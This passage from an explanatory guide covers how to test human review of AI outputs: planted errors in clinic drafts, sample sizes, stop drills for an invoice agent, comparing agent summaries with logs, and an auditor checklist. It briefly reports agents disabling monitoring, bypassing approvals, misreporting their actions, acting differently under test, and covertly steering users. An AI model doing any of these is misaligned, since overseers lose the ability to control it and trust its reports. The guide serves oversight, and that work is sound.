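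Seeds also have to look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 airport screeners to rate 600 projected images and found that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images where the software had put the weapon among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those where it was in a bag. Screeners who learn to recognise such fakes may start looking for signs of a fake instead of a weapon.

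The clinic's tester should therefore change as few words as possible in a real draft and keep the model's style. A second clinician should confirm that the original was sound and that the altered version contains only the intended error. Seeds should arrive at unpredictable times, including the end of a shift. They should also enter the system before the risk score is applied, rather than going directly into the nurse's queue, so that the test covers whether they reach her as well as whether she notices them.

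A seed must never reach a patient. The control program should keep the original draft, mark the altered one in a way the nurse can't see, and block it from being sent whatever she clicks. As soon as she decides, the screen should show that it was a test, point out the error and display the original for her to review. If the risk score doesn't route the seed to her, the program should record a miss and return the original to its normal route. The altered draft must stay unsent even if the testing software crashes. The clinic should try all this with invented patients first, and keep seeds out of medical records and training data. It shouldn't seed urgent messages, because even a short delay could do harm, and has to test those in separate exercises.

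### How many seeds are enough

Small tests give very uncertain estimates of a reviewer's catch rate. The table shows how far the true rate could be from the test result when a reviewer catches 90% of the seeds.

| Result | True catch rates compatible with it (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% |
| 27 of 30 | 74% to 97% |
| 90 of 100 | 83% to 94% |
| 270 of 300 | 86% to 93% |

Even if the nurses catch all 60 seeds, their true miss rate could still be close to 5%. They would have to catch 299 in a row to show with 95% confidence that it is below 1%. To tell a screen design with a 60% catch rate from one with an 80% catch rate, the clinic would need about 80 seeds for each.

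At one seed per working day, the clinic would have 60 in 12 weeks. If it stopped 31 of them, the true share that the whole chain stops could be anywhere from 39% to 64%. That estimate is precise enough to show a serious problem with the arrangement, but not to show whether a small change to the screen helped.

Using more seeds per day would give faster answers but would also change the nurses' behaviour. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched for a letter T that appeared in only a tenth of the displays. They found more of the real targets when the researchers added displays with known targets and told the students about them afterwards. This helped mainly with targets that resembled the planted ones. Seeding wrong doses may therefore make nurses better at catching wrong doses but do little to help them notice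 missed symptoms.

This side effect is welcome, but it means the measured catch rate holds only while the seeding continues. Seeding also isn't a substitute for other safeguards. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen.

### Signs that are easy to misread

Between tests, managers will look at the numbers their software already collects, and they will be most tempted by the approval rate, which differs little between careful and careless reviewers. If 8 of 400 drafts contained errors, a nurse who caught them all would approve 98% of the drafts, one who caught 60% would approve 98.8%, and one who read nothing would approve 100%. In a month with fewer errors, the careful nurse's rate could easily be higher than the careless nurse's rate the month before. Data Protection Report (2019) described a better rule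 from the UK regulator, which wanted organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its output.

Review time can show that nobody read a draft, for example if a nurse approves 150 words after four seconds. But it can't show that she thought about what she read, because she may have spent part of a ten-minute review on the phone. Longer reviews aren't always better. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers decided faster with the consequence screen than with the full log, and did no worse.

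If the nurse overrides many drafts, she may be alert, the model may have become worse, or she may be rejecting good drafts. If she overrides few, the model may have improved. To tell which explanation is right, the clinic needs a second clinician, who doesn't know what the nurse decided, to judge a sample of both the drafts she rejected and the drafts she approved.

Requests for evidence, such as opening the medication list, are a promising sign because they show checking as it happens. But a nurse doesn't need to open the list if the screen already shows the relevant line, and once managers count clicks, staff will click even when they aren't checking. The clinic should look at whether nurses open the evidence in cases they can't judge without it.

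Errors discovered later are also worth tracking. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record each defect in AI-generated work, its severity, how long it took to find and what kind of human review the work had received. The clinic could do the same with patients' complaints and corrections. A fall in reported errors is a sign of improvement only if people are still looking for errors as hard as before.

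### Stop drills and log checks

Seeded drafts mostly test whether people notice errors. To test whether they can stop an agent in time, the company should make a copy of the invoice agent misbehave without warning, for example by sending 20 emails a minute to a test inbox. The company should measure three delays that Pistillo and colleagues identify: from the action to the alert, from the alert to a person's review, and from the review to the repair. Whoever is on duty should carry out the stop procedure without help from the engineer who built it. Afterwards, the company should check that the queue, the sub-agents and the scheduled jobs all stopped, and that the employee could finish the day's payments by hand.

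Some drills should produce many alerts at once. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that if an incident raised 5,000 alerts and people could review only 50 a week, clearing them would take years, though they accept that staff would probably work faster in an emergency. A few dozen alerts could be too many for a company with one accounts employee.

Drills can show that a stop is broken, but they are weak evidence that it is reliable. Ten successes in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of about 26%. The company can have software test the technical part hundreds of times, but it can't test the same employee that often because the drills would no longer be a surprise.

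The company also needs to check the agent's reports. Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewing outputs alone doesn't reliably catch AI systems' errors, so someone should take a random sample of runs each month and compare the agent's summary with the control program's log. Every action in the summary should appear in the log, and the summary should include every important action in the log.

The log may be incomplete. According to Pistillo and colleagues, OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring disabled. The company should also compare the log with records that the agent can't change, such as the bank statement and the mail server's list of sent messages. A program can check each night that every payment has a matching approval. Even one payment without an approval shows that the agent can bypass the employee, however well she reviews the requests she gets.

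### Objections to testing reviewers

Workers may reasonably object that planted errors and timing logs are surveillance. The clinic should tell nurses that it plants errors, though not when, and explain who can see the results. It should report results for the whole team and use individual results for training. Individual scores would be unfair because each nurse sees too few planted errors. If ten nurses share 60, each gets six, and a nurse who catches 80% of errors on average will miss at least two of her six about a third of the time. When someone misses a planted error, the clinic should first ask whether the screen showed what she needed and whether she had time to read it. Some loss of privacy remains, which is a reason to delete timing data after each test.

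A second objection is that people will pursue the target instead of its purpose. If the clinic rewards a high catch rate, nurses can achieve one by refusing more drafts, so the clinic must also measure wrongful refusals. Managers can cheat too, by choosing easy seeds or testing on a quiet day, so somebody who doesn't answer for the reviewers' results should choose the seeds. According to the US government's audit office, GAO, the airport security agency, TSA, decided in 2015 that earlier results from one of its two secret testing programmes were unreliable and that the pass rates were probably too high. TSA hired an outside contractor to validate the tests, but GAO's *Aviation Security* later found that one of TSA's two testing offices still couldn't ensure the quality of its results, and chose what to test largely by professional judgement instead of by risk.

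Reviewers may also learn to spot the tests. Pistillo and colleagues expect such tests to overstate real performance, because both people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test. The clinic can ask another nurse to separate seeds from real errors in a mixed set. If she can, the seeds need to be more realistic. The clinic can also compare the catch rate for seeds with the rate for real errors that turn up in random samples. A large gap would mean the seeds are too easy or too obvious.

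Planted errors also work less well when the decision is a matter of judgement, such as whether to end a supplier's contract, because people may not agree on what counts as an error. Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting proposals with a clear flaw and counting how many of the proposals people override. In a trial they cite, AI agents were secretly told to favour one option, and the people using them chose it 86% of the time. Some of them might have chosen it anyway, so a company running such a test should have a second group decide without the agent's advice.

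### A checklist for an auditor

The ICO's *Human review*, part of the UK regulator's audit toolkit, asks organisations to write down their sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance, and to log when people override the AI. An auditor can give a pass on this basis only if the organisation set its targets before it saw the results. For example, if the target catch rate is 70%, catching 27 of 30 seeded errors passes because the confidence interval starts at 74%. If the target is 80%, the same result fails unless testing with more seeded errors narrows the interval enough to bring its lower end up to 80%.

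The auditor should apply the checklist separately to each kind of output or action that a person is supposed to control. A single failure means the arrangement fails, since a high catch rate doesn't help if the agent can send money without approval.

| What the auditor checks | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Whole chain | Tests follow harmful outputs from the model to their effect. | Tests cover only what reaches the reviewer. |
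| Catch rate | The low end of the 95% interval meets the target. | Only the average meets it, or nobody set a target in advance. |
| Wrongful refusals | The same tests include sound outputs, and refusals of them stay within the limit. | Nobody counts them, or they exceed the limit. |
| Choice of seeds | An independent person chose them, and they include omissions and past errors. | The reviewers' manager chose them, or they cover one kind of error. |
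| Safety of seeds | The system blocked every seed that a reviewer approved. | Any seed took effect. |
| Working conditions | Tests took place at the normal workload, including late in shifts. | Tests took place only when reviewers were fresh or had extra time. |
| Automatic checks | Tests show how many errors both the check and the reviewer miss. | The organisation multiplied two separate rates. |
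| Approvals | Every action in the outside records matches a valid approval. | Any action lacks one. |
| Agent's reports | Sampled summaries match the log, or reviewers never rely on them. | Reviewers rely on summaries that nobody has compared with the log. |
| Stop function | In an unannounced drill, the person on duty stopped everything within the time limit. | Anything kept running, or she needed permission. |
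| Taking over | She finished the urgent work by hand before its deadline. | She lacked the access, time or skill. |
| Failed tests | Each one led to a change and a new test. | The only response was to tell reviewers to be more careful. |
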